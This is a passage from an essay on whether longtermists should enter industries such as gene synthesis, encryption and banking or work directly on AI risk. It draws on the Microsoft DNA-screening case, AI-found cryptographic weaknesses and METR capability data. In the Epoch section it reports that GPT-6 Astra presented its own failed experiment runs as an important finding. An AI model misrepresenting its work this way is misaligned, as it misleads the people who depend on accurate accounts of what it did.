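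The remaining gap is that any tool working by comparison would probably miss a dangerous protein that hardly resembles anything in nature. Wittmann and colleagues judge that AI design tools are still largely unable to make such proteins, but they expect the tools to improve. Software that predicts what a sequence does, whatever it looks like, would be a better defence, but they know of none that is ready for suppliers to use.

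### How the team shared what it knew

Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two of the discovery. The team then spent 18 months to two years deciding what to publish.

They borrowed the procedure that software companies use for a "zero day", a flaw that attackers could exploit before defenders know about it. They told a few trusted people first, including biosecurity officials in the White House. They enlarged the study and checked that the repairs worked on other toxins. Around July 2024, before the public learned of the flaw, they told the IGSC's members about it and where to get the fix.

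The experts the researchers consulted gave contradictory advice. Some thought nobody should ever share information that might help someone engineer a disease, while others thought nobody could build defences without that information. The journal Science rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work.

The compromise was to publish more and put the most sensitive material in the care of IBBIS, a non-profit that works on biosecurity. It sorts the material into three tiers, according to how much each would help an attacker:

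- the redesigned sequences;
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the software caught;
- the computer code that produced them.

Researchers who want access must give their affiliation and a reason, and IBBIS explains its refusals. Horvitz gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the arrangement going indefinitely. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said that others with sensitive biological data were already discussing something similar.

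### Who made the difference in gene synthesis

Horvitz, who foresaw the problem, did not work in the industry. He knew AI and often asked how people might misuse it. This is some evidence against premise 3, that insiders have foresight. Someone at a supplier could have run the same test, but the suppliers first heard of the result from Microsoft.

Insiders made the repair possible. James Diggans had studied both computing and biology and spent five years on biodefence at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government. Twist then asked him to set up its biosecurity programme, about a decade before the study appeared. When Microsoft's unusual request reached Twist's chief executive, Diggans was already there to take it on. He also came to chair the IGSC's board, so he could reach Twist's competitors. He had both the knowledge and a way to use it, whereas in the Three Mile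 Island case engineers had understood the danger but could not get a warning to the plants.

Diggans's career is close to what the industry path recommends, but Twist created his job for its own reasons. The participants also described ordinary motives. Diggans spoke of protecting people from biological threats and, in Microsoft's account, of the public's trust in companies like his. Wittmann likes building things, and Alexanian fell in love with biology when she was about twelve. She did say that a catastrophe in her field could affect a large percentage of humanity, a worry that longtermists share. But people can fear a pandemic without having a view about the distant future, and none of the participants credited longtermism with their choice of work. If longtermist donors helped fund a non-profit like IBBIS, that would be a reason to donate, not to take a job at a supplier.

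The counterfactual impact of any one person is hard to judge. The design tools were free, and Microsoft's team reasoned that someone with the right expertise could repeat the work within hours, so somebody else would probably have found the flaw before long. The benefit was that Microsoft found it first, and Diggans told Horvitz he was glad it had. To make a difference in Diggans's job, a longtermist would have had to handle the discovery better than he did, and it isn't obvious how she could have.

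She might achieve more at one of the hundreds of suppliers with no visible screening. But a company that doesn't want to pay for screening is unlikely to hire someone to run it.

It is also unclear how much harm the repair prevented. Diggans said at a news briefing that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins. The bioengineer Drew Endy, quoted by Ticong, worries that software flaws distract from secret state weapons programmes. A state with its own laboratories can make its own DNA, so no supplier's check would stop it. Still, longtermists care most about a single attack that kills a large part of humanity, and a long run of harmless orders is weak evidence about the risk of one.

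### Screening law in 2026

The American government first tied its research money to screening in 2024. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, and will take full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

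Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must check its customers and screen orders above a minimum length, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. It must also report suspicious orders and keep its records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines will have to refuse most jobs that approved software hasn't cleared. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

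The main gap is that private buyers are free to go elsewhere. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens takes no federal money. Biosecurity experts quoted by Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), mostly welcomed the policy but listed other limits. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that DNA synthesis is only one route to a dangerous pathogen. Endy doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

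Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole American market, and the major American synthesis companies have endorsed such legislation. A law would remove the cost advantage of rivals that don't screen. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, cite industry support as one reason the idea has momentum, and warn of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. They also think foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

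The policy leaves NIST to write the detailed standards and design the tests. Someone who has run a screening system for years could help NIST avoid a standard that looks strict but catches little, and the best time to offer that help is before October 2027.

### How encryption works and why replacing it is slow

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the right key. If one stranger sent another a secret key over the internet, an eavesdropper could copy it. Public-key encryption, which dates from the 1970s, solves this problem with a pair of keys. A bank, for example, publishes one key that anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps secret the other key, which unscrambles it.

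RSA, the best-known method, makes both keys from prime numbers. Suppose the bank picks 2 and 11. It publishes their product, 22, along with the number 3. To send the number 4, a customer raises it to the power 3 to get 64, divides by 22, and sends the remainder, 20. The bank, whose secret key is 7, raises 20 to the power 7, divides by 22, and gets a remainder of 4, which is the customer's message.

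To find its secret key, the bank subtracted 1 from each prime and multiplied the results (1 × 10 = 10). It then looked for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 10. Since 3 × 7 = 21, the answer is 7. An eavesdropper who works out that 22 is 2 × 11 can find the key in the same way. Real keys are safer because the published product has more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to split a well-chosen number of that size into its primes on an ordinary computer.

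In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could quickly solve the mathematical problems behind the internet's public-key encryption. Nobody had built one, but spies could record encrypted messages and decrypt them later, so anything that had to stay secret for decades was already at risk. In 2016 NIST asked cryptographers for replacements, and in August 2024 it published the first three post-quantum standards. The new algorithms run on ordinary computers and rely on different mathematical problems, which experts think will be hard to solve even with quantum computers.

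Adopting a new encryption standard takes longer than publishing it. A bank has to find everywhere it uses the old methods, including cash machines, payment cards and software from dozens of suppliers. Both ends of a connection need the new method before either can use it. The new keys are also much longer. A common version of one standard has a public key of 1,184 bytes, while a widely used older method needs 32, and some old equipment can't handle the longer keys. Past replacements have been slow. In 2005, Chinese researchers published a serious weakness in SHA-1, a function that helped websites prove their identity, but the main web browsers accepted SHA-1 until 2017.

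Software companies that controlled both ends of a connection moved first. The messaging app Signal added post-quantum protection in 2023, and Apple did the same for iMessage in 2024. Progress elsewhere was much slower. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to find their vulnerable systems by 2028, upgrade the most important by 2031 and finish by 2035. A bank or telephone company that was on schedule could still have been listing its vulnerable systems in December 2026. In July 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), said the world was in the middle of the change.

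### The December 2026 findings

AI had already shown some skill at breaking codes. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers used the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to weaken HAWK, a candidate post-quantum method of signing documents. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also describes a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the cipher that protects most stored data. Neither result affected any system in use.

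The next findings did concern systems in use. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's most sensitive networks, urged their operators to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum encryption. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

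Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI explained in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update can remove them only by changing the method. The companies had told the American government first. They did not name the methods affected or explain how the attacks work, but they said that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had expected to take several years to finish moving their own systems, but they now plan to finish by the middle of 2027, starting with critical systems.

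Outsiders can't check much of this. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack such as the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. An attack that only makes code-breaking somewhat faster takes experts far longer to assess. The public has neither the code nor the argument behind the December findings.

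The American government's response is some evidence that the findings are serious. The two companies say its 2 December announcement referred to their discoveries, and the NSA would hardly ask for such a costly change to be hurried if the weaknesses were trivial. But Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is close.

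The gene-synthesis team could keep its discovery quiet until the suppliers had a fix, because only a few companies made the software. Encryption is spread across millions of organisations, and each has to do part of the work itself. The government therefore had to warn the public years before everyone could be safe, and hostile states learn from the warning that there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that other laboratories would make similar discoveries anyway.

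### Who had prepared, and for what

The cryptographers who worked on post-quantum standards were preparing for quantum computers. Their work helps now because the new standards do not rely on the mathematics in which the AI models found weaknesses. If NIST had waited until a dangerous quantum computer was close, there would have been nothing to switch to in December 2026.

That was partly luck. AI might have found a weakness in the new mathematics instead, and the attack on HAWK shows that a post-quantum design is not automatically safe. Green is hopeful about the timing because people are still choosing and testing the replacements, so AI can expose bad ones before anyone depends on them. He makes an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

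Collingridge's advice suggests a more dependable way to prepare than guessing which encryption method will survive. An engineer can build systems so that staff can replace the encryption without rebuilding everything around it. That would help whether a quantum computer, an AI model or a clever mathematician broke the encryption first, so she wouldn't need to predict which. An insider can also prepare for AI this way while giving her managers a reason they already accept. Few banks in 2024 would have paid for protection against AI code-breakers, but many had heard official warnings about quantum computers.

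The discoveries came from AI companies, whose staff are not on the industry path as defined here. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' code-breaking skill to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time. Anthropic's mission statement refers to "the long-term benefit of humanity", which is the closest thing to a longtermist motive in either case, but it doesn't show that a longtermist changed the outcome. OpenAI found weaknesses separately, so the world would probably have learned of the problem at about the same time without Anthropic. The government agencies presented the change as a matter of national security.

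It is also unclear whether weak encryption would matter in a hundred years. Banks can refund stolen money and replace broken systems, but nobody can make stolen information secret again. Most secrets lose their importance within decades, but a design for a pathogen or a copy of a very capable AI model could do permanent damage in the wrong hands. A longtermist would therefore have more reason to work on encryption for a biological laboratory or a data centre than for a chain of shops.

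Whatever her motive, a security engineer at such a place is in a better position after the December warning, because her managers are more likely to approve the money. If she already has a list of every system that relies on the old methods, she can start replacing the most important ones at once. Otherwise, she may spend most of 2027 making the list.

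## Entering an industry compared with working directly on AI risk

James Diggans was in the right job when Microsoft's request reached Twist, but Twist had created that job for its own reasons and would have hired someone else if he had turned it down. Premise 5, that one more motivated insider changes the outcome, depends on what that other person would have done. Even an insider who does change something may have chosen the wrong career if she could have achieved more elsewhere. For most longtermists, the main alternative to compare is working directly on AI risk.

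### Who would do the job otherwise

A worker's replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have produced the same results if the worker had not taken the job. The worker can estimate it by asking who would probably get the job instead and what that person would do differently.

Suppose a grid operator hires an engineer to test its control software. The tests take 35 hours a week, and any competent engineer would run them because the company and its regulator require them. In the other five hours, she can look into whatever worries her, and she works out how to run the network if the AI tools fail. The runner-up for the job would not have thought to do this, so nearly all her counterfactual impact comes from those five hours. If she later heads the department, she can also decide what ten other engineers look into, so her unusual aims will make more difference.

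When someone takes a job working directly on AI risk, the runner-up usually has the same goals and differs mostly in skill, perhaps not by much. The runner-up for an industry job has probably never thought about lasting harm. A longtermist's aims are therefore harder to replace in industry, but her employer gives her less room to act on them.

Acting differently from a replacement is also not enough, because the action may fail. Managers at Citigroup and Freddie Mac warned about bad mortgages, but their companies ignored them. Someone can test premise 5 by multiplying the chance that she would act where her replacement would not by the chance that her action would work. If each is 20 per cent, her presence has a 4 per cent chance of changing the outcome. Whether that justifies a career depends on the stakes. It could be enough if she might prevent a pandemic, but not if she would only save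 a bank from a bad year.

The impact of taking a job in AI safety depends partly on what the runner-up does instead. If he takes another job in AI safety, the field gains a person overall, so the impact of the person hired is larger than the small difference in skill between them. If he goes back to advertising, the field has only exchanged one person for another. If there was no acceptable runner-up, the post would have stayed empty, and nearly everything the person hired does is extra. So a longtermist comparing the two paths needs to know how hard employers find it to fill their jobs.

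### The case that nearly every longtermist should do direct work

By 2022, some longtermists were arguing that almost anyone who wants to improve the distant future as much as possible should work on AI, including most people with a background in biology.

Some argue that no other problem has as much at stake for longtermists as AI. Longtermists want humanity to survive and whatever makes life good to grow as early and as fast as possible, and superintelligence could prevent the first or speed up the second. People who hold this view also reject spreading people across several problems in case AI turns out to matter less than expected. Spreading out makes sense when the problems are about equally important, or when one is so crowded that another person adds little, and they think neither is true of AI.

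Engineered pandemics are the obvious rival to AI as an existential risk. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI at about three times the risk from engineered pandemics. Supporters of the argument think the true ratio is much higher, because a disease would have to kill almost everybody to cause extinction. They believe about a thousand survivors might be enough to keep the species going.

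Critics reply that a catastrophe can do permanent damage without killing everyone. If there is a 10 per cent chance that civilisation never recovers from a collapse, a collapse is a tenth as bad as extinction for the long-term future. Supporters accept this but think it changes little. If the chance of a pandemic causing such a collapse this century is 5 per cent, the chance of a collapse with no recovery is a tenth of that, or 0.5 per cent, compared with a risk of perhaps 10 per cent from AI. Since AI's risk is twenty times as large, they say, about nineteen in twenty longtermists should work on it.

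The last step overlooks that the right division of people depends on how much one more person would reduce each risk, which is not the same as how large the risk is. Dividing people in proportion to risk is correct if every doubling of the workforce removes the same share of either risk. But on that assumption, the next person should work on pandemics whenever fewer than a twentieth as many people work on them as on AI. Entering an industry can therefore still make sense if an insider can name the risk and show that almost nobody is working on it.

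Critics also point out that a nuclear war or a pandemic would change who builds advanced AI, when they build it and how carefully, so preventing one may also reduce AI risk. Personal fit can outweigh a difference in importance between problems. Someone with a rare talent for arms control might reduce the total risk more by working on nuclear weapons than by becoming an average AI researcher.

Supporters of direct work answer that few people are a poor fit for it, because it needs many kinds of people, including project managers, fundraisers, psychologists and even novelists. The field may have a use for all of them, but that helps an individual only if somebody will pay her to do the work.

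### Hiring for direct work in 2026

AI safety organisations say they are short of people, especially senior ones. An 80,000 Hours career review of these jobs reports two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, in which organisations said the hardest roles to fill were chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, and senior managers of programmes or people. Demand is likely to grow, since some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI's risks in the coming years. At least one non-profit plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year.

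Applicants describe something quite different. Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, describes six months spent trying to enter the field. A generalist here is roughly anyone whose skill is not research or policy, and Marais is a freelance web designer. She treated her paid work as a side project, redesigned web pages for two AI safety organisations without pay, took courses and went to a conference, where people again told her that the field needed her skills. By June she had promising leads but no contract. One reader commented that if demand for generalists were huge, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job.

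Other accounts from 2026 fit hers. Employers report hundreds of applications for a single post, and one received 670. A hiring manager said that each round usually brought at least 20 people who looked qualified to advance. A senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, which was more than she would have expected for a more senior post in another industry.

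Both sides can be right, because employers want people who have both professional experience and knowledge of AI safety, and few people do. 80,000 Hours explains that experienced outsiders often fail early because they lack "context", meaning knowledge of AI safety and of the organisation's goals. A finance director may know how to draw up a budget, but not for an organisation that thinks AI could transform the world in three years. Many organisations therefore train and promote their junior staff instead. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on such decisions.

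Someone who has management experience and knows the field may be very hard to replace, whereas many candidates have only one of the two. The 80,000 Hours review suggests that "context" matters less for narrowly defined jobs, such as setting up a payroll or computer system, but many other people can do those jobs.

When an insider moves to work on AI risk, her general skills count for more than her knowledge of the industry. 80,000 Hours is looking for people who have managed teams in fast-growing start-ups or non-profits, or who come from consulting, finance, technology or recruiting. It wants bankers for their ability to run things rather than their knowledge of loans. If a banker moves to an AI safety organisation, most of what she knows about banking may go unused, although it would still be useful to an organisation working on AI in finance.

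The evidence has limits. 80,000 Hours exists partly to persuade people to take these jobs, and employers who say they are short of staff lose nothing if too many people apply. By contrast, people who found a job quickly have less reason to write about it than Marais did. Experienced outsiders would most like to know what share of people like them get an offer, but a survey of employers can't show this. They can learn something about their own chances by applying before they resign. 80,000 Hours also describes a temporary version of the move, an "impact sabbatical", which means taking lower pay for a few years before returning to the private sector.

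### When a person's work counts most

A person can be useful in some kinds of direct work within months, while a newcomer to an industry may need ten years to gain much influence. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord set out the main reasons for doing work on existential risk earlier or later.

The main reason to wait is what Toby Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the less clearly people can see what form it will take. Someone who spends the next decade trying to reduce a distant danger may choose the wrong danger, work on the wrong part of the right one, or do something that others would have done anyway.

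Ord gives four reasons to start early. The first is course setting, since a movement heading the wrong way wastes less if someone corrects it soon. The second is self-improvement, such as getting a university degree or gaining political influence, which brings benefits for longer when it comes first. The third is growth, which means work that brings in more workers or money later. An hour spent recruiting might eventually produce a hundred hours of labour. The fourth is serial depth, which applies when a job has stages that people must finish in order, such as the storeys of a skyscraper.

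Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. But he was assuming a long wait. In a survey of 174 experts, the median guess was that AI had an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040, and leading researchers said 2050. Ord expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from building a movement to gathering flexible resources and then to specialist work. By his reasoning, anyone who now expects such AI within a few years should already be doing specialist work.

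Learning an industry is a form of self-improvement, so Ord's argument favours doing it early. However, he particularly recommended resources that would be useful whatever the final problem turned out to be, such as money and political influence. Deep knowledge of power grids is useful only if power grids turn out to matter, so a newcomer who spends ten years acquiring it is making the kind of long-range guess that Ord warned about. Someone who already has the knowledge is not guessing in the same way, because she only has to decide how to use it.

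Serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, slightly strengthens the case for insiders. To change a technical standard, engineers must draft, test, debate and vote on the change, and adding ten more engineers later will not make up for a late start. However, Ord was least certain about this effect, and the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

One reader of the essay argued that people who start early do a larger share of the work. Another replied that they also take the easiest tasks and leave harder ones for those who come later, which cancels out the advantage. The reply is correct if other people will come later. But in parts of an industry where nobody else would have worked on the problem, starting early doesn't take the easier tasks from anyone else.

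Todd's advice from May 2026 deals with much shorter periods. On the 80,000 Hours podcast he based it on when AI will be able to do AI research by itself. Each leading company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers, and Todd cited an estimate by the research group Forethought that this could plausibly squeeze five years of AI progress into one. He described three scenarios:

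- Short: the leading AI companies are right, and they have an automated researcher within a couple of years. AI that can do almost any job on a computer follows, perhaps between 2028 and 2030.
- Medium: bottlenecks, such as slower growth in computing power, delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
- Long: current methods stop working or become too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

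Some people argue that everyone should act as if the short scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person already working on the problem would make more difference with the same effort. Todd counters with the example of a student who might not have graduated by 2029. Someone who has spent ten years rising through a government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate, so it could be worth gambling on having those ten years.

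As a compromise, Todd suggests planning for slightly later than the short scenario. A person's ability rises with time while their leverage falls, and he says the best year to aim for is when the two cross. Younger people should therefore lean towards the medium scenario, while established people, who have less to gain from more preparation, can concentrate on the short one.

The point where the two curves literally cross depends on the units chosen for each. A person's impact is her ability multiplied by her leverage. If another year would raise her ability by 50 per cent while her leverage fell by 20 per cent, her impact would be 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as large, so the later year is better. Once another year would add only 10 per cent to her ability, with the same fall in leverage, her impact would be 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as large, so the earlier year is better. She also can't choose when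 AI arrives, only how ready she will be for each possible arrival date, so she has to consider how likely each date is.

### How likely the short scenario is

When Todd visited the San Francisco Bay Area in February, several people whose forecasts he respected gave a 10 per cent chance that AI research would become automated in 2026. He also cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60 per cent by the end of 2028.

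The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

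A person works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 74 times 27 hours, or a little over six doublings. If the pace continued, AI would reach year-long tasks in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028, which would fit the short scenario. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). At that speed the same progress would take more than three years, which is closer to the medium scenario.

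Forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also show how hard this is to predict. In January she guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was much too low. The November figure is only slightly above her January guess, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks by then.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace they grow by that factor in about four months.

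AI is also speeding up its own development. After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier (AP, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help and saw no obvious obstacle to more of it over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't follow the reasoning in full.

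None of this measures how soon AI could do an insider's job. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do a day of a professional's normal work. The tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. The people METR timed were skilled but had no background in the project, like a contractor on the first day, whereas an insider is valuable mainly because she has that background.

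AI does worse when tasks require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The research organisation Epoch AI tried AI on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standards it applies to staff. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but the ones they missed were important. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding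 about the models. Epoch says it would have rejected or sent back all of the work if an employee had submitted it.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 per cent. If the two sets of scores are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in a month, so the remaining gap would be a poor basis for a longtermist's ten-year plan. Epoch had also removed one task, making basic charts, because AI could already do it well enough to take over part of that work.

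Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes a broader case against the short scenario by comparing extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI improved as fast at real work as it does on METR's tests, it would do the same things in real workplaces about a year and a half later than the chart implies. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

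The autumn evidence makes an early stall look unlikely, but it doesn't decide between the short and medium scenarios. It also suggests that AI could transform AI research, where computers can check many of the results, some time before it can replace the judgement of people in hospitals or power companies. An insider might then still be learning her trade when others make the most important decisions about AI, or she might have a few extra years before the effects of faster AI research reach her industry.

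### A worked comparison

A small calculation shows how these considerations combine. All the numbers in it are invented. The value of a career choice is the sum, over Todd's three scenarios, of

probability × leverage × ability

Leverage is 3 in the short scenario, 1.5 in the medium one and 1 in the long one. Ability is how much a person could do with a given amount of leverage by the time it matters. A newcomer to an industry has almost no ability in the short scenario, because she is still learning, but a lot in the long one.

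| Choice | Ability (short, medium, long) | Leverage × ability | Value if probabilities are 30%, 40%, 30% | Value if probabilities are 60%, 30%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Newcomer to an industry | 0.2, 2, 6 | 0.6, 3, 6 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Established insider | 3, 4, 6 | 9, 6, 6 | 6.9 | 7.8 |

For the newcomer, the first total is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.18. Direct work scores 3.0 whatever the probabilities are, but only because ability rises exactly as fast as leverage falls with the numbers chosen here.

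The newcomer does as well as the direct worker in the medium-timeline scenario, 3 points better in the long one and 2.4 points worse in the short one. She comes out ahead overall only if the long scenario is at least four-fifths as likely as the short one. If her ability in the long scenario were 5 instead of 6, her total would be 2.88, and the direct worker would come out ahead. She also might not end up twice as able as someone who had spent the same decades in direct work and could have risen to a senior position there.

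The established insider does far better than either, and even better if AI arrives soon, because she is ready now. But her advantage depends on two assumptions unrelated to timelines.

One assumption is that a unit of ability does as much good in her industry as in direct work. If her industry's problem mattered only a tenth as much as AI risk in general, her 6.9 would fall to 0.69. The problem would have to matter at least 43 per cent as much (3.0 ÷ 6.9) for her to match direct work. Someone at a gene-synthesis company might be able to defend that figure, but a call-centre manager could not, however good she is at her job.

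The other assumption is that she would start direct work as a beginner. That may be true of a radiologist who retrains as an AI researcher, but it would be wrong for a manager who could become chief operating officer of an AI safety organisation. The manager's ability there might be 3, 4 and 5 in the three scenarios, which would give her a total of 6.6 with the first set of probabilities, almost the same as the 6.9 for staying. She should then move even if her industry's problem is only slightly less important than AI risk, provided she is offered the job.

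The table also leaves out replaceability, which can change the answer more than timelines do. Suppose the established insider is like the grid engineer, who chooses what to work on for five hours in forty. If anyone else would have done the rest equally well, only an eighth of her 6.9 is counterfactual, or about 0.86. That is far below the 3.0 for direct work, but direct work needs the same correction. If the runner-up for the safety post would have done 80 per cent as much good in it, and leaves the field after being turned down, the counterfactual part of 3.0 is only 0.6, and the engineer again does slightly more good by staying where she is.

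She can improve these guesses with little effort. An AI safety organisation may be willing to tell her how long its post has been empty and how closely the other candidates match her. She can also look at what her predecessor at the power company did with those five hours.

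## How the path can fail or do harm, and whom it suits

A grid engineer with five free hours a week may do some good with them, or none. She may do harm, for example by helping her company adopt AI before it is safe. Her pay and colleagues may change what she cares about, she may be too afraid to pass on a warning, and the danger she prepared for may never come. If she is young, AI may take over her job before she has any say in decisions.

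### Speeding up unsafe AI

Someone who understands both lending and AI is the obvious person to run a bank's AI project. Her managers want the project to succeed, and much of what she does to make the system safer also makes it easier to launch, because good test results reassure the board, the lawyers and the regulator.

Suppose an AI system that approves business loans has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a serious failure. Without the insider, the bank would wait five years and then use the system for five, so the risk over the decade would be about 5 per cent. Her controls cut the yearly risk to 0.6 per cent, but because of them the board agrees to launch after one year. The risk over nine years of use is then about 5.4 per cent, so the bank is slightly more likely to have a serious failure than if she had never worked there. With these invented figures, she reduces the risk only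 if she brings the launch forward by less than about three years and four months.

Her best reply is that the bank would have launched anyway. If its rivals already use such a system, it won't wait five years, and her controls are almost entirely beneficial. Delay can also be dangerous, as when a hospital is slow to adopt AI that detects cyberattacks. Her reply is weaker if she works at a company that others copy, because an early launch there may lead to a dozen more.

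She can lower the risk by choosing a job in testing or audit, where her bonus doesn't depend on launches. She can keep a list of the launches she has reviewed and what changed because of her. If she has approved twelve systems without delaying or altering any of them, she is probably only adding to their credibility.

### When a harmful employer is worth joining

Some companies do harm whatever one employee does. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises against nearly all jobs whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even when the benefits look larger. Such a job may violate people's rights, and the person considering it has probably misjudged whether the benefits outweigh the harm. She may overlook less obvious harms, such as damage to the reputation of everyone she works with later. She is also likely to be too optimistic about an option that looks unusually good,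 especially if it would bring her money or status. Often a similar job is almost as useful and does no serious harm.

80,000 Hours allows exceptions when the benefits are far larger than the harm. Its rough impression is that many people would accept a ratio of 100 to 1. People who judge actions only by their consequences might accept 10 to 1, and those who give more weight to moral rules might require more than 1,000 to 1. Below the chosen ratio, she should ask four questions:

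- Would she be harming people as a means to her goal?
- Are the people who lose out doing so without their consent?
- Does the arrangement exploit one group?
- Is it unjust?

If any answer is yes, she should probably refuse. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits two to five times as large may justify it.

These ratios are easier for a donor to use than for an insider. 80,000 Hours considers someone in finance who gives $50,000 a year to a malaria charity, which it thought would save about seven lives. It estimates that the donation does more than 50 times as much good as an average job in the sector does harm. An insider has no comparable figure, and longtermism makes the problem worse. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion people is worth eight lives in expectation, even without counting anyone born later, so with stakes that high almost any job would pass the test.

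She should therefore be able to name the decision she expects to influence, and find someone who has influenced a similar decision from the same position. If she plans to join an industry to improve it, 80,000 Hours also recommends asking people outside the industry first, and considers the plan more acceptable if her own work doesn't directly cause the harm.

Defence is the hardest case among the key industries. 80,000 Hours lists weapons development among the jobs that probably do too much harm, though it admits that the list isn't based on thorough research. It also thinks a career in national security can be justified, partly because governments have so much influence over AI. An engineer has a fairly good justification for designing the checks on who can take control of a drone fleet, because that work is itself a safeguard. She would have a much weaker one for spending ten years improving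 the drones' aim in the hope of influencing their controls later.

### How pay and colleagues change people

A person who joins a bank to prevent a catastrophe spends her days with people who are trying to raise profits. They decide her bonus and promotion, and some become close friends. 80,000 Hours warns that habits and norms strongly influence behaviour. She may put off her plan until after the next promotion without ever deciding to abandon it, and by then she may need a banker's salary to pay her mortgage.

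There is little data on how often this happens. In 2018 Joey Savoie, who co-founded a programme that trains people to start charities, published an informal count of 38 people he had known in effective altruism, the movement that provides much of longtermism's support. After about five years, roughly half were no longer contributing at a similar level.

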